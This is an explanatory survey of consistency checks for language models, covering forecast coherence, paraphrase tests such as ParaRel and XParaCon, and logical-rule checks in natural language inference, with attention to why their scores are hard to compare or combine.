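# Early consistency checks for language models, and why their scores are hard to compare or combine

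## What a consistency check is and how it produces a number

A consistency check tests a language model when the tester does not know the right answers. The tester asks the model several logically related questions and checks whether the answers can all be true together. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that, in reply to separate questions, gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the 2024 election. Before the vote, nobody can tell which forecast is wrong. Even afterwards, the result cannot refute either forecast on its own, because events with a 60% probability fail to happen four times in ten. But only one party can win, so the true probabilities add up to at most 100%, while the forecasts add up to 120%. At least one forecast must therefore be too high by ten percentage points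 or more.

The 60/60 forecast is an error whoever wins. A common penalty for forecasts is the squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. (The average of this penalty over many questions is the Brier score.) If either of the two parties wins, the 60/60 forecast has a total penalty of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, while a 50/50 forecast has 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. If a third candidate wins, the penalties are 0.72 and 0.50. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) proves a general version of this result. Call a set of stated probabilities coherent if at least one probability distribution could produce them together. For any incoherent set, there is a coherent set with a lower penalty in every possible outcome, but no coherent set can be improved on in every outcome. The proof covers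 the squared penalty and every other "proper" rule, meaning a rule under which forecasters expect to do best by stating what they believe.

The same fault can lose someone money. A person who gives each party a 60% chance of winning would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the first party wins, and another 60 cents for the matching ticket on its rival. They would spend $1.20 and collect at most a dollar. Philosophers and economists call a set of bets that loses money whatever happens a Dutch book.

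### The general form

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, wrote down the pattern behind such cases. If some inputs stand in a certain relation to one another, then the correct outputs must stand in a certain relation too, and people can often verify this without knowing any of the correct outputs. Paleka and colleagues restate the pattern for forecasts. Write R for the relation over the questions, S for the relation over the answers, and F for the forecaster, which turns each question x into a probability. A consistent forecaster satisfies

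R(x₁, …, xₙ) ⟹ S(F(x₁), …, F(xₙ)).

In a negation check, R holds when the second question is the denial of the first, and S requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. In an implication check, R holds when the first event cannot happen without the second, and S requires the first probability to be no larger than the second. Fluri and colleagues give the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the 2026 World Cup at 50%. Whether or not that figure is accurate, the model has to give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. A tuple is a set of questions that satisfies R, such as a question and its denial.

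The third ingredient is a violation score, a number computed from the answers to one tuple that measures how far they break the rule. Paleka and colleagues require it to be zero exactly when S holds. This requirement is weak because it fixes only the zero point. For a negation check with answers p and q, the gap |p + q − 1| meets it, and so do the square of the gap and ten times the gap. If no third party can win, the 60/60 forecast scores 0.2, 0.04 or 2, depending on which is used. All three are legitimate violation scores, and the definition doesn't specify how any of them relates to a score from a check on another rule.

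### Five steps from questions to a figure

Every check goes through the same five steps, and researchers make different choices at each.

Someone must first write the related questions. Paleka and colleagues took base questions from forecasting websites, news articles and lists of topics, and used a language model to turn them into tuples. They used another model call to discard tuples that did not fit the intended logic. Where a tuple joined two base questions, they also ranked the combinations by relevance to avoid unrelated pairings, such as the value of SpaceX given the size of Sri Lanka's rice harvest. Other researchers start from an existing dataset and alter its text. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, gathered 191 relations of this sort from earlier papers and ran 36 of them, including synonym swaps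 and typing mistakes.

Next the tester obtains the answers, a step called elicitation. It includes choosing the prompt, the sampling settings, the number of runs, and whether the model sees one question at a time or several. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026), which covers 15 models and 365,100 elicitations on stock-market data, reports that the coherence of the forecasts varied strongly with the elicitation method. A consistency score therefore describes a model together with a procedure for questioning it. It is also not always clear which answers should agree. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, advises testers to assign the model one role for each batch of questions, because it is unclear whether a model playing two different roles should state the same probabilities.

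The tester then decides whether the answers agree. Comparing probabilities takes only arithmetic and some tolerance for noise, but comparing free text requires a judge. Cho and colleagues used a small language model that rates the similarity of two texts, and counted answers as equivalent above a rating of 0.8 and as different below 0.4. They chose both cut-offs after inspecting preliminary results by hand. The method made mistakes on some cases that a person would find easy, such as two answers that both said the answer was unknown but in different words.

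Fourth, the tester scores the disagreement. Some researchers record only pass or fail, and others compute a graded violation score like the gap above. Last, the tester combines the scores into one figure, first across tuples and then, often, across checks. For example, if a model answers three negation tuples with 0.60 and 0.60, 0.50 and 0.52, and 0.90 and 0.10, the gaps are 0.20, 0.02 and 0, and their mean is about 0.07. For the same answers, the violation rate, which is the share of tuples whose score exceeds a threshold, is one in three if the threshold is 0.1 and two in three if it is 0.01.

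Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, reviewed research from 2019 to 2025 and found this variety at every step. Researchers had no agreed definition of consistency, and their test sets ranged from a few hundred items to tens of thousands. Some studies reworded the input, while others sampled several outputs from the same input. Sampling at high randomness settings can inflate inconsistency by making the model produce words it would normally avoid. Early studies compared answers by matching words, and later ones compared them by meaning. Most studies then took a simple average.

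### What a violation proves, and what a pass leaves open

A violation shows that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not which. If a model gives a 60% chance to both an event and its opposite, the true chances might be 60% and 40% or 40% and 60%, which would make one answer wrong, or 10% and 90%, which would make both wrong. Fluri and colleagues point out that a single counterexample proves that a model is inconsistent, whereas proving that it is consistent on all inputs is hard for most properties.

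Even the small conclusion assumes that the questions stand in the relation R and that the tester compared the answers correctly, and either assumption can be wrong. Cho and colleagues examined 967 reported violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. Most of the others came from a flawed alteration of the question or a flawed comparison of the answers. One alteration, meant to imitate a misspelling, turned "capital" into "apitpul", and a different answer to that question is hardly a fault in the model. Fluri and colleagues mostly used rules that must always hold, and checked machine-written paraphrases by hand. They accepted finding fewer faults so long as those they found were real.

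Randomness also affects the score. When Cho and colleagues repeated 99,099 failed tests until each had run ten times, 62% failed in more than half of the runs and only 28% failed in all ten. Fluri and colleagues take the view that a model which often contradicts itself by chance alone does not deserve trust where the stakes are high, which is stricter than treating the unstable cases as noise. Their view seems right for a user who will see one answer and act on it, but it means a raw violation count mixes unstable answers with settled, contradictory ones.

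Passing a consistency check proves much less than failing one, because a model can be wrong in the same way every time. A model that gives the two parties 99% and 1% and another that gives them 1% and 99% both score zero on the negation check, but they can't both be good forecasters. In experiments by Cho and colleagues, about 27% of all tests passed even though the original answer was wrong according to the dataset's label, and about 10% failed with a wrong original answer. The tests therefore missed roughly seven in ten wrong answers. *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (2021) gives an extreme example, a model that was 100% consistent but that the paper describes as incapable of understanding language.

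Andrews considers the strongest possible consistency check, one that covers every implication of the probability rules for a given set of answers. If a model passes, at least one probability distribution fits all its answers, and no further logical test of those answers can reveal a contradiction. Andrews stresses that this distribution may still describe the world terribly. Most published checks cover only one rule at a time, so a model can pass one and still contradict itself elsewhere in the same answers.

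### Origins in software testing

The idea of a consistency check is older than language models. Software testers normally compare a program's output with the correct output, whose source they call an oracle. Many programs have no practical oracle. For these, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed deriving new test cases from old ones whose outputs looked fine. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, nobody can easily confirm that a reported distance of 34 is the shortest. But if the links run both ways, the shortest route back must also have length 34, and if the route passes through some third point, the shortest distance from the start to that point and the shortest distance from there to the end must add up to 34. *Metamorphic Testing* reports that reruns of this kind exposed a bug planted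 in such a program.

Fluri and colleagues describe their checks as a form of metamorphic testing, a method that has since become common for language models. In their survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reviewed 93 studies that combine the two. They divide the method into four phases: produce a first input, transform it into follow-up inputs, run the system on all of them, and check whether the expected relation holds. These phases cover three of the five steps above, which are writing questions, collecting answers and deciding whether the answers agree. They leave out the score and the summary, which a programmer looking for a bug doesn't need because one failure is enough reason to inspect the code. People who evaluate language models had to add both steps because they usually want to know how inconsistent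 a model is and whether another is better.

The relations also became less exact when testers applied them to language. Cho and colleagues observe that the rule that x² equals (−x)² cannot produce a false alarm, because a tester can negate a number exactly. There is no equally exact way to paraphrase a sentence.

### Why evaluators want tests without answers

Fluri and colleagues considered three situations in which it is hard to judge whether a model's answers are correct. The model may be better at the task than any person who could mark its work, as chess programs are. The answer may not exist yet, as with forecasts. Or people may disagree about the right answer, as they do over legal decisions. A more practical reason to use consistency checks is that they don't need correct labels, which cost money.

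In 2023 the argument from superhuman ability was about future systems, at least outside games, but in forecasting it now applies to current ones. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. In September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Those results come from questions that resolve within months. For forecasts about the middle of the century, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) points out that researchers do not want to wait fifty years for their results. A consistency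 check on such a forecast takes minutes. The checks are still needed for skilled systems, because *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) finds that forecasting systems able to compete with experts still break elementary rules of probability when asked related questions separately.

### The complaint about early scores

For these purposes, the number from the fifth step has to be meaningful, and the early checks were criticized on this point. Paleka and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the 2023 paper by Fluri and colleagues, object that it used an ad hoc metric for each check, meaning a formula devised for that check alone, with no derivation linking it to the others. The 2023 paper scaled all its scores from 0 to 1, but this did not give them a common unit, and Paleka and colleagues say it was unclear how to compare or aggregate them. They instead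 score each violation by the profit a trader could guarantee from it.

Some papers still score different rules with different formulas. Yuan and colleagues use a squared error for negation and an unsquared one for nested events, such as winning by 1% and winning by 5%. Before correction, their forecaster scores 0.047 on negation and 0.019 on nested events. This doesn't mean it handles negation worse, because squaring alone turns a gap of 0.2 into 0.04. Yuan and colleagues mainly want to know whether each score falls after they retrain a model to reconcile the forecasts, and any fixed formula works for comparing scores on the same rule before and after retraining. Using different formulas becomes a problem when someone wants to identify which rule a model breaks most badly, or to rank two models by a single overall score.

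## Checks that ask the same question in different words

The simplest relation between two questions is that they mean the same thing. A consistent model must give the same answer to both, and a tester needs no probability theory to see whether it does. Researchers have still scored this kind of check in many different ways.

### ParaRel

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a test that much of the later work on paraphrases builds on. ParaRel was designed for BERT and similar models, which learn to fill in missing words, so its questions are sentences with a gap. "Homeland premiered on ___" and "Homeland originally aired on ___" should both get the answer Showtime, the network that broadcast the series.

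The facts come from a large collection of subject, relation and object triples matched to Wikipedia text. For each of 38 relations, such as a person's place of birth or a product's maker, the researchers gathered sentence patterns with the same meaning. They started with one pattern per relation from an older test of factual knowledge and added the correct entries from an automatically produced list of paraphrases. They then searched Wikipedia for other ways of stating the same facts and wrote more patterns themselves. Two other experts corrected the patterns and discarded any they could not agree on. This left 328 patterns, between 2 and 20 per relation.

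To test a model on one fact, Elazar and colleagues put the subject into every pattern for that relation and leave a gap for the object. The model has to choose from the objects that the data contain for the relation, such as Paris, London and Tokyo for places of birth. Otherwise it might complete "originally aired on" with "tv", which is reasonable English but not the name of a network. They point out that restricting the choices makes the test easier. They score consistency only on the 31 relations with a single right answer per subject, because giving two different neighbours of Greece, for example, is not a contradiction.

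They then compared the answers to every pair of patterns. A relation with n patterns has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so eight patterns give 28 comparisons for each fact. Fierro and Søgaard (2022), in *Factual Consistency of Multilingual Pretrained Language Models*, who translated ParaRel into 45 other languages, write the score for one relation as

consistency = (1/|D|) Σ_d [2 / (n(n − 1))] Σ_{i<j} 1[f(tᵢ, d) = f(tⱼ, d)].

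Here D is the set of facts, f(tᵢ, d) is the model's answer when pattern i contains the subject of fact d, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The overall score is the unweighted average of the scores for each relation.

In 2021, BERT-large had the highest consistency of the seven models tested, at 61.1%, and ALBERT-base had the lowest, at 49.8%. BERT-large scored 92% on questions about capital cities but 44% on questions about who owns what. Asked in three different wordings who developed iCloud, it answered Microsoft, Google and Sony. Even when two wordings had the same sentence structure and main words, and differed in little more than tense or word order, its answers disagreed about a fifth of the time.

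Elazar and colleagues also scored a baseline that always gives the most common answer for the relation. It is 100% consistent, because its answer doesn't change with the wording, but 23.1% accurate. They therefore also reported a stricter measure, the share of facts that a model gets right in every pattern. BERT-large scored 29.5% on this measure, and the baseline scored 23.1%.

The same problem appeared when they tried to make a model more consistent. They trained BERT-base further so that its probabilities over the possible answers would match across patterns, while continuing its ordinary training on filling in missing words. On relations left out of this training, consistency rose from 58.2% to 64.0% and accuracy from 45.6% to 47.4%. Without the ordinary training, consistency rose to 80.8%, but accuracy fell to 16.9%, worse than always guessing the most common answer.

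### What the revised ParaRel found

In *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency*, Hagström, Saynova and colleagues (2023) checked the ParaRel data and found that some subjects had several right answers after all. For instance, the data listed both Sony and Nintendo as the maker of the SNES-CD. They deleted these duplicates and dropped the relation for official languages, where 280 of 900 entries were duplicates. Their version, ParaRel*, has 30 relations and 21,830 facts, down from 23,097. BERT-large scored 0.60 on it, so the duplicates had hardly affected the overall result.

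Newer models did better. LLaMA scored 0.67 with 7 billion parameters and 0.71 with 65 billion. Two versions of Atlas, a much smaller model that looks up Wikipedia passages before it answers, scored 0.74 and 0.77. Different wordings can lead Atlas to different passages, but that seems to explain only part of its inconsistency. When Hagström and colleagues gave the smaller version the same relevant passages for every wording, its score rose only from 0.74 to 0.79, and roughly a fifth of the pairs still disagreed.

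They also found that the score depends on features of the test that have little to do with what a model knows:

- Some answer lists contain both "biology" and "science", or both "Glasgow" and "Scotland". Exact matching treats these as disagreements. BERT-large scored 0.51 on relations with such overlaps and 0.67 on the others.
- Some patterns are poor English, such as "died at Edinburgh". Within the affected relations, the agreement of LLaMA-65B was 0.77 between two natural patterns, 0.62 when one was awkward and 0.39 when both were.
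- Some subjects give the answer away, as with the maker of the Nokia N9. BERT-large scored 0.81 on facts of this kind and 0.55 on other facts from the same relations.

The comparison for overlapping answers is the weakest of these, because it compares different relations, which may also differ in difficulty. The other two compare cases within the same relations, and the effects are larger than the difference between LLaMA's smallest and largest versions. Even removing the full stop at the end of each English sentence lowered BERT's consistency from 0.57 to 0.53 in Fierro and Søgaard's tests. They also warn that their results are not directly comparable with the original ParaRel figures, although the formula is the same, because they filtered the facts.

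### From matching words to matching meanings

Exact matching is tolerable when a model picks one word from a list. It breaks down when the model writes sentences, since "I love cats" and "felines are my favorite" express much the same thing and share no words. Raj, Rosati and Majumdar (2022), in *Measuring Reliability of Large Language Models through Semantic Consistency*, kept ParaRel's average over pairs but replaced the test for identical answers with a function f that rates how well two answers agree:

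consistency = [1 / (n(n − 1))] Σ_{i≠j} f(yᵢ, yⱼ),

where y₁, …, yₙ are the answers to n paraphrases of one question. If f is 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others, this is ParaRel's score again. The sum covers each pair in both directions, which matters for some choices of f. "She was born in Paris" implies "she was born in France", but the reverse doesn't hold.

The choice of f turned out to matter a great deal. The researchers took the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and put them to models in 3,962 paraphrases. For the same set of answers from OPT-2.7B, a small model from 2022, they obtained four very different scores on a scale of 0 to 100:

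| How f compares two answers | Consistency of OPT-2.7B |
|---|---|
| BERTScore, the similarity of the words' numerical representations | 90.3 |
| A classifier that detects paraphrases | 37.6 |
| A classifier that detects whether one answer implies the other | 27.4 |
| ROUGE-1, the overlap in words | 11.6 |

BERTScore also barely distinguished between models. Every model in the study scored between 85 and 93 on it, while scores from the paraphrase classifier ranged from 4.6 to 62.2. Raj and colleagues attribute this to BERTScore measuring similarity, since two answers can be similar while contradicting each other. For example, "he was born in 1920" and "he was born in 1930" contradict each other but differ in only one word out of five.

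To find out which function comes closest to human judgement, three volunteers labelled 903 pairs of answers as consistent or inconsistent. The rank correlation with their labels was 0.70 for the implication classifier, 0.54 for BERTScore, 0.52 for the paraphrase classifier and 0.32 for word overlap. These results support using the implication classifier to rank answers by consistency. They don't show that 27.4 is the right score for OPT-2.7B, because adding 50 to every score would leave the correlations unchanged.

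A year later, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, proposed a more general form,

consistency = (1/n) Σᵢ S(yᵢ, Y₋ᵢ),

in which S measures how well one answer fits with all the others, written Y₋ᵢ. If S is the average of f over the other answers, the result is the pairwise score from 2022. Their main alternative sorts the answers into groups instead. The tested model first shortens each of its answers to a few words, and a second language model judges which of them mean the same. This produces k groups C₁, …, C_k, and the score is their entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are:

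entropy = −Σᵢ (|Cᵢ|/n) log₂(|Cᵢ|/n).

Entropy is 0 bits if all the answers fall into one group and log₂ n bits if no two of the n answers agree, so lower entropy means a more consistent model. Entropy matched human labels better than any pairwise measure, with an absolute correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.73 for the implication classifier. Raj and colleagues caution that any mistake in judging whether two answers agree directly affects the score.

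Another drawback of raw entropy is that its maximum depends on the number of answers collected. This probably explains a conflict in their results for text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022. They tested it once with reworded questions and once with a fixed question at different temperatures, the setting that controls randomness. According to the paraphrase classifier, the model was much more consistent across temperatures (82.1%) than across rewordings (53.9%). According to entropy, it was slightly less consistent across temperatures (1.6 bits against 1.4). There were four rewordings, and four answers cannot have an entropy above 2 bits. The temperature test must have collected more answers, because one model averaged 3.2 bits on it, which requires at least nine.

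### One set of answers, several scores

To see the differences, suppose a model answers five paraphrases of a question with A, A, A, B and B.

| Measure | Calculation | Score | Perfect consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 3 pairs of A and 1 pair of B, out of 10 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Majority share | 3 of 5 answers are A | 0.6 | 1 |
| Unanimity | the answers are not all the same | 0 | 1 |
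| Entropy | −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 | 0.97 bits | 0 |

All four calculations are correct, but a reader who sees only the score could think the model is fairly consistent or completely inconsistent, depending on which calculation was used. A conversion table would not solve this, because the measures can also rank two models in opposite orders. If one model's eight answers split four and four, its pairwise agreement is 12 of 28 pairs, or 0.43, and its majority share is 0.5. If another model gives five answers that agree and three that differ from them and from one another, its pairwise agreement is lower, at 10 of 28 pairs, or 0.36, but its majority share is higher, at 0.63.

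The number of paraphrases also affects the measures differently. If a model would answer A to 60% of all possible wordings and B to the rest, and a tester picks wordings at random, the expected pairwise agreement is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, however many wordings the tester picks. The chance of a unanimous result is 0.52 with two wordings, about 0.09 with five and less than 0.01 with ten. Unanimity scores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same number of paraphrases, a problem that pairwise agreement at least avoids.

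Scores that combine consistency with accuracy have the same ambiguity. If A is the right answer, the model scores 0 on the strict measure of Elazar and colleagues, which requires every answer to be right. It scores 0.3 on Fierro and Søgaard's similarly named "consistency-accuracy", which is the share of pairs in which both answers are the same and right.

### XParaCon

Recent checks use questions more like those people ask chatbots, but they still differ in how they are scored. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) measures how much a model's accuracy changes between wordings, so unlike ParaRel's consistency score, it needs an answer key. The questions are multiple-choice and cover general knowledge and mathematics. Each comes in three wordings: the original, a paraphrase by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and one by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model sees each wording with eight random orderings of the options, which makes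 24 runs per question.

For each wording, Choi computes the share of the eight runs that the model gets right. The next steps are to take the standard deviation of the three shares, average it over all N questions and apply a negative logarithm:

XParaCon = −log₂[(1/N) Σᵢ SD(aᵢ₁, aᵢ₂, aᵢ₃)].

Suppose a model answers three wordings of a question correctly in eight, six and four of eight runs, giving shares of 1, 0.75 and 0.5. Their standard deviation is 0.20 with the population formula and 0.25 with the sample formula, so XParaCon for this question alone would be 2.29 or 2.00. Choi does not specify which formula applies. The choice shifts every model's score by the same 0.29, so it does not affect rankings within the paper, but anyone comparing a new model with the published figures needs to know which formula Choi used.

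Because of the logarithm, each additional point means that the average standard deviation is half as large. A model whose accuracy never changes between wordings would score infinity, even if it gives a different wrong answer for each wording. In the five-answer example, XParaCon would register no inconsistency if the right answer were C.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest scores, with 3.43 on general knowledge and 5.16 on mathematics. Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest, with 2.19 and 1.92. These scores correspond to average standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.03 for Claude and 0.22 and 0.26 for Llama. Part of this gap arises because Choi selected questions on which Llama's answers were unstable, but did not select for instability in the other models. The benchmark keeps only the questions for which Llama got all eight runs right on one or two of the three wordings but not on all three, which is about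 a third of the candidates.

Choi also trained three small models to restate a question before answering it. On general knowledge, Llama's score rose from 2.19 to 2.63, but some of this gain may come from the prompt, since only the trained models received one telling them to paraphrase the question first. In mathematics, Llama became more consistent while its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 68.5%, and Mistral-7B became more accurate but slightly less consistent.

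### Many measures side by side

In *Same Question, Different Answers* (July 2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues published a set of measures instead of choosing one. They tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers kept only those that differed enough in wording and passed two automatic checks for equal meaning. Human reviewers checked about 1,250 of the question pairs and agreed with the automatic verdict on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the dataset. The researchers ran the models without random sampling so that differences between answers would come from the wording.

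The researchers turn each answer into a label, such as correct, incorrect or not attempted. With P_l as the share of a question's paraphrases that receive label l, they define three measures of spread:

- Mode share is max P_l, the majority share from the example, and equals 0.6 for A, A, A, B, B.
- IID-mismatch is 1 − Σ P_l², the chance that two paraphrases drawn at random have different labels. The example gives 1 − 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.48. Pairwise disagreement for the same answers is 0.6. The figures differ because IID-mismatch allows the same paraphrase to come up in both draws.
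- Normalised entropy is the entropy divided by log k, where k is the number of paraphrases, and equals 0.42 in the example.

Dividing by log k corrects for the number of paraphrases, but the result can reach 1 only if every paraphrase can get a different label. With eight paraphrases and two labels, the worst case is an even split, which scores 0.33.

Other measures in the set depend on which answer is right. If A is correct in the five-answer example, average accuracy is 0.6 and majority-vote accuracy is 1. The score is also 1 if one correct answer is enough, but 0 if all five must be correct. GPT-4.1 answered 76.3% of TruthfulQA questions correctly with the original wording, 85.7% in at least one wording and 58.5% in every wording. Faghih and colleagues interpret the 85.7% as the model's latent knowledge and the 58.5% as what it can do reliably. Both figures also depend on how many paraphrases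 the tester tries, since each extra wording can raise the first and lower the second.

Their main finding is that total accuracy can stay almost constant while many individual answers change. Average accuracy across the paraphrases stayed within 7.3 percentage points of accuracy on the original wording. But for up to 23% of questions, the label on the original wording differed from the most common label across the paraphrases. The clearest case is Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, where accuracy was 16.9% both on the original wording and by majority vote across the paraphrases, although 23.1% of the labels changed.

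Faghih and colleagues attribute such cases to errors that cancel out, with right answers lost on some questions and gained on others. Their figures suggest that this explains about half of the mismatches. The model lost 33.8% of its originally correct answers and gained correct answers on 6.9% of the other questions, and each of these amounts to 5.7% of all questions. Together they account for about 11 of the 23 points. The remaining changes must be between "incorrect" and "not attempted", which cannot affect accuracy. A user might mind a model that sometimes declines to answer much less than one that sometimes gets the answer wrong, but the mismatch rate counts both equally.

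For the mathematics problems, the researchers calculated the measures of spread twice, once with the labels "correct" and "incorrect" and once with the numerical answers as labels. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, LLaMA-3 8B had an IID-mismatch of 0.11 with the correct/incorrect labels, slightly better than the 0.13 of Qwen-3 0.6B. With numerical answers as labels, the order reversed, with LLaMA-3 8B at 0.45 and Qwen-3 0.6B at 0.31. LLaMA-3 8B got far more of these problems wrong, and the correct/incorrect labels treat all wrong answers as the same.

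## Checks that apply a logical rule to yes-or-no answers and labels

Questions with different meanings can also constrain one another's answers. Most checks of this kind use one of four rules:

- **Negation.** A statement and its denial cannot both be true. *Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) gives the example of a model that affirms both "X is an organism" and "X is not an organism".
- **Symmetry.** Some relations hold in both directions. If one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first.
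- **Implication.** A model that accepts that an albatross is a bird has to accept that it is an animal. The rule also works backwards: if everything made of metal conducts electricity, something that doesn't conduct electricity isn't made of metal.
- **Transitivity.** Some relations carry over along a chain. If a poodle is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal, a poodle is a kind of mammal.

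When answers are yes or no, or labels from a short list, each tuple either passes or fails. The obvious summary is the violation rate, but that rate depends on which tuples the tester counts.

### Two violation rates from the same answers

In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) studied this problem in natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and labels the pair "entailment" if the hypothesis follows from the premise, "contradiction" if the two cannot both be true, and "neutral" otherwise.

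Under the symmetry rule, a pair of sentences is a contradiction if and only if the swapped pair is one too. The transitivity rules involve three sentences, P, H and Z. For example, if P entails H and H contradicts Z, then P must contradict Z. One older model broke this rule on the sentences "John is on a train to Berlin", "John is traveling to Berlin" and "John is having lunch in Berlin".

Li and colleagues tested models on unlabelled text. They drew 100,000 random triples of photo captions on the same topic for transitivity, and built 100,000 pairs in the same way for symmetry. They then calculated two rates:

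global violation rate = examples that break a rule / all examples

conditional violation rate = examples that break a rule / examples where the "if" part of a rule holds

The violation rate is lower over all examples than over those where the rule applies, because a model cannot break an if–then rule when the "if" part is false. A BERT model trained on SNLI, a standard dataset for the task, broke symmetry in 18.6% of all examples but in 60.3% of those where the rule applied. For transitivity, the figures were 4.7% and 14.9%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the share of examples where the rule applied, a little under a third in both cases. When the model called a pair contradictory in one order, it usually chose a different label in the other, which a reader who sees only the 18.6% could miss.

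The paper also gives the label counts for one run of a BERT model trained on SNLI and a second dataset, MultiNLI. Of the 100,000 pairs, the model labelled 10,712 as contradictions in both orders and 16,091 in only one, so the global rate is 16.1% and the conditional rate is 16,091 / 26,803 = 60.0%. Li and colleagues then trained the model further with a penalty for breaking the rules. Afterwards it labelled 4,025 pairs as contradictions in both orders and 1,302 in only one, which gives rates of 1.3% and 24.4%. The global rate fell to about a twelfth of its earlier value, and the conditional rate to about two fifths. Most of the fall in the global rate came from the model predicting fewer contradictions, which would have cut that rate to 3.2% even if the conditional rate had stayed at 60.0%.

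The effect is even stronger for some of the transitivity rules:

| If the model's labels are | they also require | Global rate, before and after | Conditional rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| P entails H, H entails Z | P entails Z | 0.7%, 0.2% | 16.0%, 15.1% |
| P entails H, H contradicts Z | P contradicts Z | 1.8%, 0.2% | 49.6%, 46.5% |
| P is neutral to H, H entails Z | P does not contradict Z | 1.2%, 0.2% | 9.0%, 1.8% |
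| P is neutral to H, H contradicts Z | P does not entail Z | 1.0%, 0.1% | 9.3%, 4.8% |

After the extra training, the model still broke the second rule in almost half of the cases where it applied. The rule's global rate was very low because those cases had become rare, as the share of pairs that the model labelled neutral rose from about 60% to 84%. The choice of rate also changes how the rules rank. Before the extra training, the first rule had the lowest global rate of the four but the second-highest conditional rate.

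Li and colleagues want both rates to be low. A model can lower the global rate by rarely giving the labels that trigger a rule, and the conditional rate is then more informative about its consistency. A model that labels everything neutral has a global rate of zero, but its conditional rate is undefined because the denominator is zero. Li and colleagues warn that training on the rules without labelled examples can push a model towards labelling everything neutral. The conditional rate, however, doesn't show how often inconsistencies occur in a given dataset.

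The extra neutral labels in the experiment may well have been right, since random captions often have little to do with each other. Accuracy on the labelled test sets rose slightly, from 90.1% to 90.2% on SNLI and from 83.5% to 84.2% on MultiNLI.

The two rates can also rank models differently. When Li and colleagues used only 1% of the training data, a model trained on SNLI broke symmetry in 36.7% of all examples, compared with 29.1% for one trained on MultiNLI. But the SNLI model had the lower conditional rate, 70.6% against 83.1%. Symmetry and transitivity results are even harder to compare, because random labels would break the symmetry rule twice as often as the transitivity rule.

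### BECEL and its five types of consistency

To bring order to the competing definitions of consistency, Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *BECEL*, sorted the existing checks into three classes. Semantic consistency is what the paraphrase checks measure. Logical consistency means making decisions without logical contradiction. Factual consistency means not contradicting known facts or the given context. They left the third class out of their benchmark because other tests already covered it, and divided the second into four types. This gave five types to test:

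| Type | What the model has to do | Cases that count |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic | Keep its label when a text is paraphrased | All |
| Negational | Change its label when a text is given the opposite meaning | All |
| Symmetric | Keep its label when two texts swap places | All |
| Transitive | Give the label that follows from two earlier ones | Those where both earlier labels were correct |
| Additive | Keep the label that two texts share when they are joined | Those where both earlier labels were correct |

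The inconsistency score is the share of counted cases that the model fails. Under the additive type, which was new, a model that labels two film reviews negative should also label them negative when they are joined into one text. One model labelled two gloomy reviews negative separately but positive when joined.

The transitive score from Jang and colleagues is a conditional rate, like the score from Li and colleagues, but it covers different cases. Li and colleagues count every case where the model's own labels trigger a rule, even if those labels are wrong. Jang and colleagues count only cases where the first two labels are right, then check the third against the correct label. Their score needs an answer key, and it misses contradictions that arise when either of the first two labels is wrong.

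The negation score also counts some pairs of answers as failures when they don't contradict each other. For SNLI, Jang and colleagues took pairs whose correct label is entailment and reversed the meaning of the hypothesis, which changes the correct label to contradiction. A model that answers "neutral" both times fails because its label didn't change. Both answers are wrong, but they are compatible, since a premise that doesn't settle whether a statement is true doesn't settle whether its negation is true either.

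Researchers disagree on when symmetry applies. Li and colleagues apply it only to contradictions, while others also apply it to neutral pairs. In the run with 16,091 violations, also requiring neutral labels to stay the same after the swap would raise the total to 45,408, or 45.4% of all pairs. Many of the added cases would not be real inconsistencies. For example, "a man is walking" is neutral towards "a man is walking a dog", but the second sentence entails the first. Jang and colleagues therefore used only contradictions from SNLI. From another dataset, RTE, they used all pairs without entailment, because they found that its premises are always more specific than its hypotheses.

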